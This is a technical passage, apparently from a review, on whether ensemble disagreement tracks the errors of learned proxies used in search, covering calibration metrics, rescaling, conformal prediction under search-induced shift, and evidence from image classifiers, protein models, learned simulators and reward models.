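Apart from sampling error, the calibration error is zero when σ is the right size in every bin. It is also zero for a constant σ equal to the model's overall prediction error, which is useless for telling candidates apart. Levi and colleagues therefore also report how much σ varies, measured as its standard deviation across examples divided by its mean.

ENCE rises with the number of bins because smaller bins have noisier errors. With 1,000 examples, normal errors and a perfect σ, it is about 6% with 10 bins and 13% with 50. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins and that outliers distort it. Binning by σ also tests consistency but not adaptivity, a distinction drawn in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*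 (2023). σ is consistent if it is right on average among examples that share a value of σ, and adaptive if it is right for each kind of input. If σ is too small for long answers and too large for short ones, ENCE can look good when both kinds fall in the same bins. Computing ENCE separately for each kind would expose the problem.

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, compared 13 of these measures on 26 datasets and found that they often gave conflicting assessments of the same result, so a researcher could report only the favorable ones. ENCE and a criterion that combines coverage with interval width were the most dependable in their comparison. The study was about calibration, so it is no reason to drop the ranking checks.

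Reward models need different checks because their held-out data contain preferences rather than true scores. *RewardUQ* builds an interval around each answer's score, converts the two intervals into lower and upper bounds on the probability that people prefer the first answer, and penalises lower bounds that exceed the observed rate of preference. Bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would incur no penalty, so *RewardUQ* also counts the pairs whose score intervals do not overlap, which are those the model ranks confidently. A good model ranks many of these pairs correctly and few incorrectly.

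### How high the correlation can be

A perfect σ doesn't correlate perfectly with the errors. It gives the width of the distribution from which an error comes, and a draw from a wide distribution is often close to zero. Suppose each error is σz, where z is a standard normal draw independent of σ, so that calibration is perfect by construction. Let c be the standard deviation of σ across examples divided by its mean. The average of |z| is √(2/π), and the Pearson (ordinary linear) correlation between σ and |σz| works out as

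c√(2/π) / √(1 + c² − 2/π).

At c = 0.5 this correlation is 0.399/0.783, or about 0.51. It is 0.31 at c = 0.25 and 0.68 at c = 1, and it never exceeds 0.80 however widely σ varies. So a correlation of 0.5 on held-out data can mean either that σ is as good as it could be or that it varies widely and is mediocre. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (2024) advises against validating σ by its correlation alone unless there is a target value. A designer can simulate a target by multiplying each held-out σ by a fresh standard normal draw, correlating the absolute values of the results with σ, and repeating this a few hundred times.

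Held-out examples that all resemble the training data tend to have similar σ. This makes c small, so the formula gives a low correlation even if σ would rise sharply on unfamiliar inputs.

### Rescaling σ

Suppose five held-out examples have errors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, with σ of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. σ is clearly too small. Levi and colleagues multiply every σ by one factor s, chosen to make the held-out values as probable as possible under normal distributions with standard deviation sσ. This means minimising, over n examples with errors e_i,

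Σ [ log(sσ_i) + e_i² / (2s²σ_i²) ],

and setting the derivative to zero gives

s = √[ (1/n) Σ (e_i/σ_i)² ].

(The objective printed in the 2019 paper has a minus sign before the second term, which would leave it without a minimum.) The ratios of error to σ are 2, 2, 1, 3 and 3. Their squares average 5.4, so s is about 2.32. Five examples give only a rough estimate of s. When errors are normal, its relative standard error is about 1/√(2n), or 32% for five examples and 5% for two hundred.

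If the two examples with the largest errors instead get σ = 0.1 and the other three get σ = 0.2, the same formula gives a factor of 3.33.

| Check | σ | σ × 2.32 | Reversed σ × 3.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with error | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Mean error after discarding the higher-σ group (0.32 before) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Coverage at one σ | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Coverage at two σ | 60% | 100% | 100% |
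| ENCE, one bin for each value of σ | 1.35 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

After rescaling, a σ that ranks the errors almost perfectly has the same coverage as one that ranks them backwards. Rescaling can't correct the backwards ranking, because multiplying every σ by the same factor, such as 3.33, leaves their order unchanged. If the search subtracts βσ from the score, multiplying σ by a factor also has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor, so rescaling doesn't help a designer who already tunes β by trial and error.

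Adding a constant does not improve the ranking either. *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models* (2021) replaces σ with aσ + b, with a and b fitted to held-out errors. In one test on synthetic data, the errors divided by the calibrated estimate had a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 1.006, close to the ideal 0 and 1. But a line fitted to the actual errors against the estimates had a slope of −9 instead of 1, so larger estimates went with smaller errors. A slope that steep suggests the estimates hardly varied. In most of the other tests, the slope was close to 1.

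### Recalibrated regression

Errors need not be normal, and then no single factor gives the right coverage at every level. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, correct each level separately:

1. Treat each prediction as a full distribution, for example a normal with mean f̄ and standard deviation σ.
2. For each held-out example, compute p, the probability that this distribution gives to values at or below the measured one.
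3. For each p, count the share of held-out examples whose own value from step 2 is at or below it.
4. Fit a non-decreasing curve R to these pairs and replace each stated probability p by R(p).

If 80 of 100 measured values fall below the stated 95% point, R(0.95) is 0.80 and the method relabels that point as the 80% point. When the predictions are normal distributions, the recalibrated lower limit is f̄ − qσ, where the multiplier q depends on the level but is the same for all inputs. Like multiplying every σ by a single factor, this leaves the ranking of inputs by σ unchanged.

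Recalibration reduced the calibration error of a dropout network on all eight small datasets tested, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. The recalibrated network also did better on all eight than five-member deep ensembles and dropout with learned rates. Kuleshov and colleagues did not recalibrate the ensembles, however, which gave their method an advantage in that comparison. In a simulated grocery business, where a planner used a learned model of demand to decide what to order, the business earned $61,690 with recalibration, 1.3% more than the $60,894 it earned with a deep ensemble.

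Levi and colleagues object that this standard of calibration is too easy to meet, and prove it with an example in which σ is pure noise. Every true outcome y is a standard normal draw. For each input, the model draws an independent standard normal z and predicts a Cauchy distribution (a bell shape with very heavy tails) centred on zero with width |z|. The ratio of two independent standard normal draws has a standard Cauchy distribution, and so does y/|z|. The stated probabilities are therefore correct at every level, even though the widths are unrelated to the outcomes. Kuleshov and colleagues do say that calibration alone is not enough and that intervals should also be narrow, but a narrow average width doesn't show that the wide intervals are in the right places.

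### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction also turns σ into intervals, and adds a guarantee that holds for a finite number of examples and any proxy. The version that splits the data works as follows:

1. Train the proxy on part of the data and keep m measured examples for calibration.
2. For each calibration example, compute |y − f̄|/σ.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate α and let q be the k-th smallest of these ratios, where k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
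4. For a new input, report the interval f̄ ± qσ.

If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its ratio is equally likely to have any rank among all m + 1 ratios, so it is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. With the five examples above and α = 0.2, k is 5 and q is 3. With α = 0.1, k is 6, but there are only five ratios, so the interval must be infinite.

The guarantee holds even if σ is useless, because q grows until the intervals reach the target coverage. But if σ ranks the inputs' errors poorly, the intervals will be wider than necessary for some inputs and too narrow for others. The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so 90% coverage overall could mean 95% on the ordinary nine-tenths of sequences and 45% on the unusual tenth.

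### Why random held-out data is the wrong test for a search

All these methods assume that the proxy's inputs will resemble the held-out ones. A search breaks that assumption by selecting inputs that the proxy overestimates and by moving to unfamiliar inputs.

Choosing the top-scoring candidate can ruin calibration by itself, even if the inputs haven't changed and σ is accurate for typical candidates. Suppose 100 candidates have equal true value, and each prediction has an independent normal error whose standard deviation is exactly σ. For a random candidate, the true value lies within two σ of the prediction 95% of the time. For the top-scoring candidate, this happens only if the largest of the 100 errors is below two σ, which has probability 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, the probability is about 60%.

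Calibration is also hard to check on unfamiliar inputs. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, examined a proposal to estimate a classifier's error rate on new data, without labels, from how often two trained copies disagree. The proposal works if the ensemble is well calibrated on the new data, but checking that requires labels from the new data, so the argument is circular. They also found that deep ensembles were less well calibrated the more their members disagreed, even on familiar data. They studied classifiers, but the circularity applies to any proxy.

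A better test uses held-out examples that resemble what the search will return. There are several ways to choose them.

| Held-out examples | What the test can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Poor σ near the training data | Unfamiliar inputs and selection |
| Highest measured values | Poor σ among good inputs | Overestimates, because the proxy tends to underrate these examples |
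| Highest predicted scores | Overestimates caused by selection | Inputs unlike any measured so far |
| Farthest from the training data | A σ that fails to grow with distance | Selection |
| The search's own proposals | Both problems at once | Stronger searches than the one tested |

Splitting the data by predicted score resembles a search more closely than splitting by measured value. The laboratory could train a proxy on 5,000 of its 10,000 sequences, score the other 5,000 with it, and test σ on the 50 with the highest predictions. This is a small search over inputs whose values the laboratory already has. If it instead trained on the worst 80% of sequences by measured value and tested on the best 20%, the errors would mostly be underestimates, whereas a search suffers from overestimates. Some sequences are in the best 20% because of lucky noise, and a proxy that has seen only low values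 tends to predict too low for the rest.

To split the data by distance, the laboratory could train on sequences with at most one binding site and test on those with two. If σ does not rise on the test sequences, there is no reason to expect it to rise on sequences with twelve. A developer of reward models could hold out the longest answers, or answers from a different language model. The result depends on how distance is measured, since two sequences that differ in many letters may share every feature that affects activity, while changing one letter can destroy a binding site.

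The most direct test of the uncertainty estimate is to measure the search's own proposals, which requires a round of experiments. With fifty proposals, a coverage estimate of 90% has a standard error of about four percentage points. The result applies only to searches of similar strength, because a longer search will reach other inputs.

### Conformal prediction when the search chooses the inputs

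Conformal prediction can partly correct for unfamiliar inputs by giving more weight to the calibration examples that the search would have been likely to propose. The weight is the likelihood ratio

w(x) = (probability that the search proposes x) / (probability of x in the training data).

Each calibration ratio counts in proportion to its weight, so q becomes a weighted quantile. The new candidate also has a weight, and because its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinite. With 99 calibration examples of weight 1 and α = 0.1, for example, a candidate with a weight above 11 has more than a tenth of the total weight, so its interval is infinite. This is correct because the calibration data contain too little evidence about such a candidate.

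The usual weighted method assumes that the new inputs are independent of the training data. Search violates this assumption because the training data determine the proxy, which in turn determines the proposed inputs. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift and give two solutions. One, for when data are plentiful, is to set aside a calibration set that neither the proxy nor the search has used. The proxy then doesn't depend on the calibration set, so the usual weighted method applies.

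With little data, every example has to serve for both training and calibration. In that case, the method tries each possible value y for the new design. It adds the design to the data with that value, leaves out one example at a time, retrains the model, and calculates how likely a search using the retrained model would have been to propose the omitted example. The value y stays in the interval if the design's error, given y, is not unusually large compared with the weighted errors of the other examples. A naive implementation trains n + 1 models for each value tried, where n is the number of original examples. Ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights) and Gaussian processes need only n + 1 models in total, but deep networks usually require too much computation for the method to be practical.

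The guarantee requires the relation between input and outcome to be the same for old and new inputs. The designer must also know the likelihood ratio, which is realistic if the laboratory made its training sequences by random mutation at known rates and the search samples from an explicit distribution. Gradient ascent has no such distribution, although a designer can run it many times and estimate one. The search must never propose an input that had zero probability under the training distribution. The coverage is an average over training sets and over single designs drawn from the search, so it does not extend to the best of a thousand designs, where the selection problem returns.

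Fannjiang and colleagues tested the small-data method on fluorescent proteins, using measurements of all 8,192 combinations of two options at each of thirteen positions. They trained on 96 to 384 of these and sampled designs with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted value), where a larger λ means a stronger search. On the blue-fluorescence data, coverage of the 90% intervals stayed near 0.9 and never exceeded 0.924. The intervals widened as λ rose. At λ = 6 with 96 or 192 training examples, many intervals spanned the dataset's whole range of values and were therefore uninformative.

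Their large-data test used the protein shell of a virus that carries gene therapies. They held out a million of the dataset's 8.6 million measured sequences for calibration and testing. To get designs with known values, they sampled from the held-out sequences with the probabilities that the search would have given them. Coverage was close to 0.9 for every λ from 1 to 7, but at λ = 7 more than 17% of designs had infinite intervals. The number of test designs also fell from several thousand at λ = 1 to single digits at λ = 7. Any test that draws its designs from existing measurements will run short of them as the search gets stronger. Both experiments measured raw errors without dividing by σ, so they support the weighting but provide no evidence about disagreement. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) applies the same weights to the virus data and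 obtains well-calibrated predictions of the whole distribution of outcomes instead of a single interval.

A search for high values needs only a lower limit on each candidate's true value. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, replaces the absolute error with (f̄ − y)/σ, which is large only when the proxy overestimates, and accepts a candidate if the lower limit f̄ − qσ is above a target. The weights are calculated from the proxy, assuming that the search favours each input by a factor of exp(f̄/T), where a smaller T means a stronger search. In a synthetic test where the limit was meant to hold for 90% of candidates, it held for 41.6% with the ordinary unweighted method and 99.0% with the weighted one. The weighted method accepted 16.7% of candidates, and nearly all of those met the target, compared with 41% of all candidates.

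However, the test favoured the method. Choi wrote σ as a formula with a bump almost exactly where the proxy's overestimate peaks, so the setup ensured good ranking. The test also supplied the true T, because most of the limits were useless when T was estimated. All the candidates lay outside the training range, where the theorem does not apply. The theorem also needs exact weights, and it covers only one fresh candidate, so it does not bound the share of failures among accepted candidates.

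*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing how strong a search to run. If a designer estimates the risk at each strength and picks the strongest search that looks safe, the choice favours strengths whose risk was underestimated by chance. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it voids the conformal guarantee. The paper's method starts from a source of designs whose failure rate is known to be acceptable, and caps how many times more likely the new search can be than that source to produce any given design. It raises the cap step by step, reweights the calibration data at each step, assumes the worst possible outcome for the unseen design, and stops before the estimated risk first exceeds α. The guarantee then applies to the selected search, with an extra allowance for how much the cap would change if one calibration example were different.

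One test of the method used artificial sequence-design problems in which some sequences are impossible to make. Without a limit on the failure rate, more than 80% of proposals soon became infeasible. Allowing a failure rate somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than setting no limit, probably because fewer evaluations went to impossible sequences. The experiment controlled feasibility rather than the proxy's error, but a designer could define failure as a true value below some threshold. The method's guarantee requires exact likelihoods, but in practice the method uses approximate weights. It controls the average failure rate of the proposals, so a laboratory that builds only the highest-scoring one has no guarantee for that design.

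## Whether disagreement has tracked error in practice

Researchers have tested whether disagreement tracks error in image classifiers, models of proteins and molecules, learned simulators and reward models. Most of these tests use held-out data with some degree of distribution shift, where the test inputs differ from the training inputs, but few use inputs chosen by a search. Some of the most encouraging results concern a model's average error over a whole dataset, whereas limiting a search requires identifying the individual inputs that the proxy gets wrong.

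### Average error in classification

The simplest measure of disagreement between two classifiers is the share of inputs to which they give different labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, compared this disagreement rate with the test error, the share of inputs that a network labels wrongly. They trained pairs of image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), varying settings such as width, depth and batch size from pair to pair. The test images came from the same source as the training images.

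Two networks that each have a test error of 10% could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of inputs, but in practice the disagreement rate was close to the test error. The test error was typically between 0.9 and 1 times the disagreement rate when the networks had trained on separate halves of the data. When they had trained on the same data and differed only in starting weights or data order, as in a deep ensemble, it was between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so disagreement tended to understate the error somewhat.

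Across all the networks, R² and Kendall's τ (a rank correlation based on how many pairs are in the right order) were generally above 0.85. Some of that came from the contrast between networks trained with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, and networks trained without it. Within each group, R² was around 0.7 and τ around 0.6.

The relation also held under some distribution shifts. Jiang and colleagues used PACS, a dataset with the same seven classes of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the disagreement rate was close to the test error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

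The proposal that Kirsch and Gal called circular comes from this work. It rests on a proof that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated. Suppose that 80% of the networks from many training runs label a certain kind of image "cat" and 20% label it "dog". Two networks drawn at random disagree with probability

1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32.

If 80% of such images are cats, a randomly drawn network is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. But the error rate is 0.20 if all of them are cats and 0.80 if all of them are dogs. The disagreement is 0.32 in all three cases, so it matches the error only when the ensemble is calibrated on those images.

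Kirsch and Gal show that the proof doesn't need an ensemble, because the same argument applies to a single network's output probabilities. They also point out that this kind of disagreement measures total uncertainty. If the images are too blurred for anyone to tell cats from dogs, more training data will not lower the 0.32. The match between the two rates is therefore not evidence that disagreement isolates epistemic uncertainty.

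### From average error to single inputs

Even when the disagreement rate equals the test error, disagreement misses many errors. Suppose two networks in a two-class task each mislabel 10% of inputs and disagree on 10%. Exactly one of them is wrong on every disputed input, so each is wrong alone on 5% of inputs, and both are wrong on another 5%. Half of each network's errors are therefore on inputs where the two agree. If the test error is 1.3 times the disagreement rate, that share is 62%.

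Disagreement is still informative in this example. With matching error rates, each network is wrong on half of the disputed inputs and only 5.6% of the others. A search that avoided every disputed input would have a much lower error rate, but the networks would share all the remaining errors, so a penalty on disagreement could not remove them.

Kirsch and Gal trained 25 large image networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how error varied with disagreement within a dataset. They sorted test images by the ensemble's disagreement and computed the error and calibration of all images below a rising threshold, both for CIFAR-10's own test images and for CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. As the threshold rose, the test error grew almost linearly with the average disagreement, apart from a constant offset. The calibration error also grew, and it was larger on CINIC-10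 than on CIFAR-10. Kirsch and Gal found the same deterioration in calibration on ImageNet and PACS. In these tests, disagreement was a better guide to which images were riskier than to how large the risk was.

An ensemble was better calibrated when it averaged its members' probabilities than when each member had to name a single class. Naming a single class discards the difference between a member that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure.

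Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested how well such methods predict average accuracy under many kinds of shift. They used 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, 27 of images and two of text. One of the ten methods they compared uses the agreement between models to predict each model's accuracy. For each dataset, they computed the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true rankings of the models.

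| Test data | What differs from the training data | Rank correlation for the agreement method |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Photographs collected afresh by a similar procedure | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption, such as added noise | 0.99 |
| PACS | Artistic style | 0.91 |
| FMoW | Time and region of satellite images | 0.86 |
| DomainNet | Artistic style, with more variety | 0.43 |
| TerraInc | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.42 |
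| CelebA | Demographic group | 0.16 |
| CheXpert | Demographic group | −0.53 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied the tissue images | −0.64 |

The correlation was above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, so agreement was one of the better methods. One of the failures was CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair. Most of the training images show blond women and dark-haired men, but the test images show blond men. Models that have learned to treat sex as a sign of hair colour label these men "not blond" with high confidence. Yu and colleagues suspected that such misleading correlations cause the failures, so they also split PACS by class, which creates subgroups without a strong misleading correlation. The correlations for agreement were then between 0.68 and 0.92. The failures matter more for a search, because a search that lengthens answers or multiplies binding sites exploits the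 same general kind of misleading correlation.

Even a correlation of 1.00 in this benchmark only relates disagreement to error across whole models. Suppose three models have test errors of 5%, 10% and 20%, and their disagreement rates are the same. Disagreement then ranks the models perfectly, but by the calculation above, with two classes, half of each model's errors can still lie where the networks agree. A developer could use such a result to choose between proxies, but it gives little help in choosing between candidates scored by one proxy.

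### Proteins and molecules

Greenman, Amini and Yang (2025), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering*, tested seven methods of estimating uncertainty on individual sequences. Five used the same convolutional network and estimated uncertainty with dropout, an ensemble or one of three other techniques. The other two were a Bayesian linear model and a Gaussian process. The data covered variants of GB1 (a domain of a protein that binds antibodies), variants of AAV (the virus used in many gene therapies), and the heat stability of proteins from many families.

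The eight tests had different degrees of shift between training and test data. Three split the data at random. In the hardest GB1 test, the models trained on sequences with a single mutation and predicted sequences with several. In the hardest AAV test, they trained on randomly mutated sequences and predicted designed ones, which is closer to the situation of a laboratory about to build sequences proposed by a search.

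On the hardest tests, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was near zero for most methods, and some correlations elsewhere in the benchmark were negative. Predictions correlated with measured values much better than uncertainties did with errors. A proxy can therefore be useful for ranking sequences even when its σ is nearly useless for identifying which predictions to distrust.

Ensembles were often among the most accurate of the convolutional models but also among the worst calibrated. On most tests with little or moderate shift, ensembles and dropout ranked errors less well than the leading methods. Those were networks that output a variance with each prediction, and evidential networks, which output the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. The variance networks are meant to estimate noise in the outcome. They may have done well partly because error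 was measured as the gap between a prediction and a measured value, which includes measurement noise, and a method that predicts this noise will rank those gaps well. They performed poorly when the shift was large.

On GB1, the average interval generally widened as the shift increased, as it should. On AAV, most methods gave intervals of about the same average width in every test, although the errors were larger on the harder ones. σ would therefore have been little help in detecting unfamiliar AAV sequences. When Greenman and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of measurement, the average σ on the test sequences fell in some cases and rose in others as data were added.

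Changing how protein sequences were encoded did not reliably make σ better at ranking errors. Greenman and colleagues compared a plain encoding of the amino acids with features from ESM-1b, a language model trained on protein sequences. The ESM-1b features ranked errors better in 29 of 51 comparisons. They often improved predictions substantially on the hardest tests, so better features can improve the proxy's predictions without improving its σ.

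Measurement noise could make a good σ look poor. By the earlier formula, a perfect σ that is 0.5 for half of the sequences and 1.5 for the rest has a correlation of 0.51 with the size of the error. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each measured value lowers the correlation for the same σ to about 0.13. But noise alone probably doesn't explain the GB1 results, because all the GB1 tests use the same measurements and differ only in how the sequences are divided into training and test sets. Larger errors under greater shift should also be easier to detect against a fixed amount of noise.

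Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, compared several uncertainty methods, including ensembles and dropout, on five regression datasets of small molecules. No method was clearly better than the rest, and none reliably ranked predictions by their error across the datasets.

### Learned dynamics

The closest test to a real search comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where the proxy is a learned simulator. Each network in an ensemble predicts the next state and the reward from a robot's current state and action. The search looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high total reward in the simulator. In the offline version, the networks train on a fixed set of recorded movements, and researchers don't test the policy in the real environment until it is finished.

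In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) compared six measures of uncertainty with the true error of the predicted next state. They used recorded movements of two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, under policies that ranged from random to expert. Because the robots were simulated, the researchers could compute the true next state for any state and action.

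In their transfer test, the ensemble trained on recordings from one policy and predicted recordings from others. Their second test used movements that the search itself produced:

1. Train policies inside the learned simulator for 500 iterations, with no penalty for uncertainty.
2. Compare the total reward that the learned simulator predicts for each policy with what the policy earns in the true environment, and keep the five policies with the greatest overestimates.
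3. Run these policies in the learned simulator and record each uncertainty measure at every step.
4. Load each state and action into the true environment and compute the squared error of the predicted next state.

The table gives the rank correlations with that error, averaged over all the datasets for each robot.

| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
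|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation, including the members' noise estimates | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between two members' predictions | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise estimate from any member | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence between one member and the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

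The ensemble standard deviation here is the square root of the total variance, so it combines disagreement between members with the noise they estimate. The largest gap between two members measures only disagreement, and its correlations with error are only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The noise estimates also track error well on their own, even though the environment has no noise, probably because each network learns to output a larger variance where its predictions are poor.

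If the ranks behave like those of two correlated normal variables, a rank correlation of 0.82 means that, for two randomly chosen steps, the one with the larger σ has the larger error about 81% of the time. At 0.61 this falls to about 72%, compared with 50% by chance. The search weakened the relation considerably for HalfCheetah and left it unchanged for Hopper. Lu and colleagues conclude from the HalfCheetah result that better penalties are needed for the errors that arise in practice.

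Their measure of error also makes high correlations easier to reach than in the protein tests. The error in a predicted next state is an average of squared errors over several quantities, such as joint angles and speeds, so chance affects it less than it affects the error in a single number.

Errors in the learned simulator come as occasional spikes and often do not build up steadily, so a designer may only need to detect the worst ones. Lu and colleagues therefore tested how well each uncertainty measure worked as an alarm for the largest errors. When the largest 1% of errors counted as spikes, the ensemble standard deviation was higher at a spike than at an ordinary step 93% of the time. Its average precision, which is the share of alarms that are real averaged over different thresholds, was 0.25, so about three alarms in four were false. Random alarms would score about 0.01. A strict threshold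 would stop many harmless steps along with the harmful ones.

The same measures were worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than at detecting large errors. Lu and colleagues defined unfamiliarity as the distance to the nearest recorded state and action. A random step from the 10% with the largest errors had a higher σ than a random step from the rest with probability 0.90. For the 10% with the largest distances, the probability was 0.79. This could be an advantage, because the learned simulator may be accurate in some unfamiliar states, and a policy should be free to use them. It could also indicate feature collapse, in which a network gives two very different inputs nearly the same internal representation. All the members might then treat an unfamiliar state as a familiar one.

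Adding ensemble members did not reliably make the uncertainty estimates track error better. On Hopper, the best number of members depended on the recordings and on the uncertainty measure, and estimates from a larger ensemble sometimes correlated less with the error. More members reduce the sampling noise in σ, which should help it rank predictions by error, so this result suggests that sampling noise was not the main limit. The distribution of the ensemble standard deviation changed little as members were added, whereas measures that take a maximum over members grew with the size of the ensemble. A penalty based on the standard deviation is therefore easier to tune.

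The second test was more favourable to disagreement as a signal of error than a search with a penalty would be, for two reasons. First, the exploiting policies were not penalised for disagreement. A search that subtracts σ from the reward will favour states where σ is too small for the error, and the correlation on those states could be lower than 0.61. Second, the test measured errors in the state, many of which have little effect on the total reward, while a search is harmed by overestimates of that total.

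### Reward models

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran an early test of reward model ensembles. The members all started from the same pretrained language model but differed in the initial weights of the final layer and in the bootstrapped sample of preference data they were trained on. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement correlated only weakly with error. Gleave and Irving suspected that sharing a pretrained model made the members too similar.

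Noisy preferences also make a weak correlation between disagreement and error more likely. If people prefer one answer 70% of the time, a perfect reward model still gets 30% of individual comparisons wrong, and it has no epistemic uncertainty that could predict which ones. An ensemble can therefore be well calibrated even when its disagreement correlates weakly with its errors. If every member predicts 0.7 on such comparisons, the ensemble is perfectly calibrated and its disagreement is zero.

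*RewardUQ* is a much broader comparison. It covers 20 small heads on a frozen language model, eight LoRA adapters, MC dropout with 20 masks before the final layer, and a Bayesian linear head, which calculates σ from a single model. Each method was trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. All were tested on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons in chat, safety and reasoning. RewardBench differs from the training data, but its answers did not come from a search against the reward models being tested.

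To rank the methods, the study combines its counts of confident pairs (those whose score intervals do not overlap) into one score. Let w be the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, C₊ the share that it ranks confidently and correctly, and C₋ the share that it ranks confidently and wrongly. The ranking score is

C₊ / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − C₋ / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

A model with w = 0.8, C₊ = 0.48 and C₋ = 0.04 scores 0.46. A model with the same accuracy but σ = 0 for every answer, which makes it confident about every pair, scores 0.40. If its accuracy were 90%, it would score 0.62 without any uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* limits this problem by excluding badly calibrated settings before it ranks the rest. Still, a higher ranking score can come from better accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence that σ tracks error.

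The Bayesian linear head led in most settings but trailed the ensemble of small heads on the smallest preference dataset. The starting model mattered most for the methods that keep it frozen. Small heads and the Bayesian head did much better on a language model already trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons, than on a general-purpose one, where they fell behind LoRA ensembles and MC dropout. This is probably because heads on a frozen model can use only its existing features, whereas LoRA ensembles and MC dropout adjust the features during training.

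Larger models brought diminishing returns in the ranking score, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods. With starting models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, the average gap between predicted and observed preference rates was below 0.1, and the corresponding error for the bounds was below 0.01. One exception was the ensemble of small heads on a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, whose bounds were much less reliable. The settings had already passed a calibration check on held-out training data, so the RewardBench results show that calibration carried over to a moderately different set of comparisons. The study left out reinforcement learning to examine the estimates in isolation, so it did not test whether calibration would hold during a search that favors overrated answers.

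### Dropout compared with ensembles

Scalia, Grambow and colleagues (2019) made the most direct comparison of dropout and ensembles among these studies. In *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction*, they tested MC dropout, deep ensembles and bootstrapped ensembles with graph convolutional networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. Both kinds of ensemble consistently outperformed MC dropout. Molecules unlike the training data remained a challenge.

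The protein benchmark also used one network design for both methods, but no method was consistently best. It found that ensembles are often badly calibrated, which matters less for a search because a designer can rescale σ. In *RewardUQ*, the comparison between LoRA ensembles and MC dropout is less direct. The dropout model trained with a different loss, and its reward was how much training changed the log-probability of an answer. A difference between the two methods could therefore come from the loss or from the source of disagreement. Lu and colleagues did not test dropout.

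On balance, the evidence favours ensembles over MC dropout where training several models is practical. But the clearest result comes from one study of molecules, and the advantage of ensembles may not hold for reward models that share a pretrained base.

The choice between MC dropout and deep ensembles appears to matter less than the setting. Disagreement tracked error well for whole image classifiers under mild shifts and for single steps of a learned simulator, where the rank correlation stayed between about 0.6 and 0.8 even under policies that exploited the simulator. The correlation was weak for reward models fine-tuned from the same language model, and close to zero for protein sequences far from the training data. Part of this difference comes from noise, which is present in protein measurements and human preferences but not in the simulated robots. The part that noise does not explain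 is a concern for sequence design, because searches tend to move toward distant sequences.

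## Lowering the score where predictions disagree

The simplest way to use disagreement is to change the score that the search maximises and leave the search procedure itself unchanged. A scoring rule combines the M predictions for a candidate into one number, which best-of-n, gradient ascent or reinforcement learning then maximises. Four rules are common.

| Rule | Score for candidate x | What the designer sets |
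|---|---|---|
| Ensemble mean | μ(x) | Nothing |
| Lower confidence bound | μ(x) − βσ(x) | β |
| Variance penalty | μ(x) − λσ(x)² | λ |
| Lowest member | smallest of f₁(x), …, f_M(x) | Number of members |

Here μ(x) is the mean prediction f̄(x), and σ(x) is computed with a divisor of M instead of M − 1. With reward models, every rule except the mean needs centred scores.

### One example under each rule

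Suppose five networks predict the activity of three DNA sequences.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
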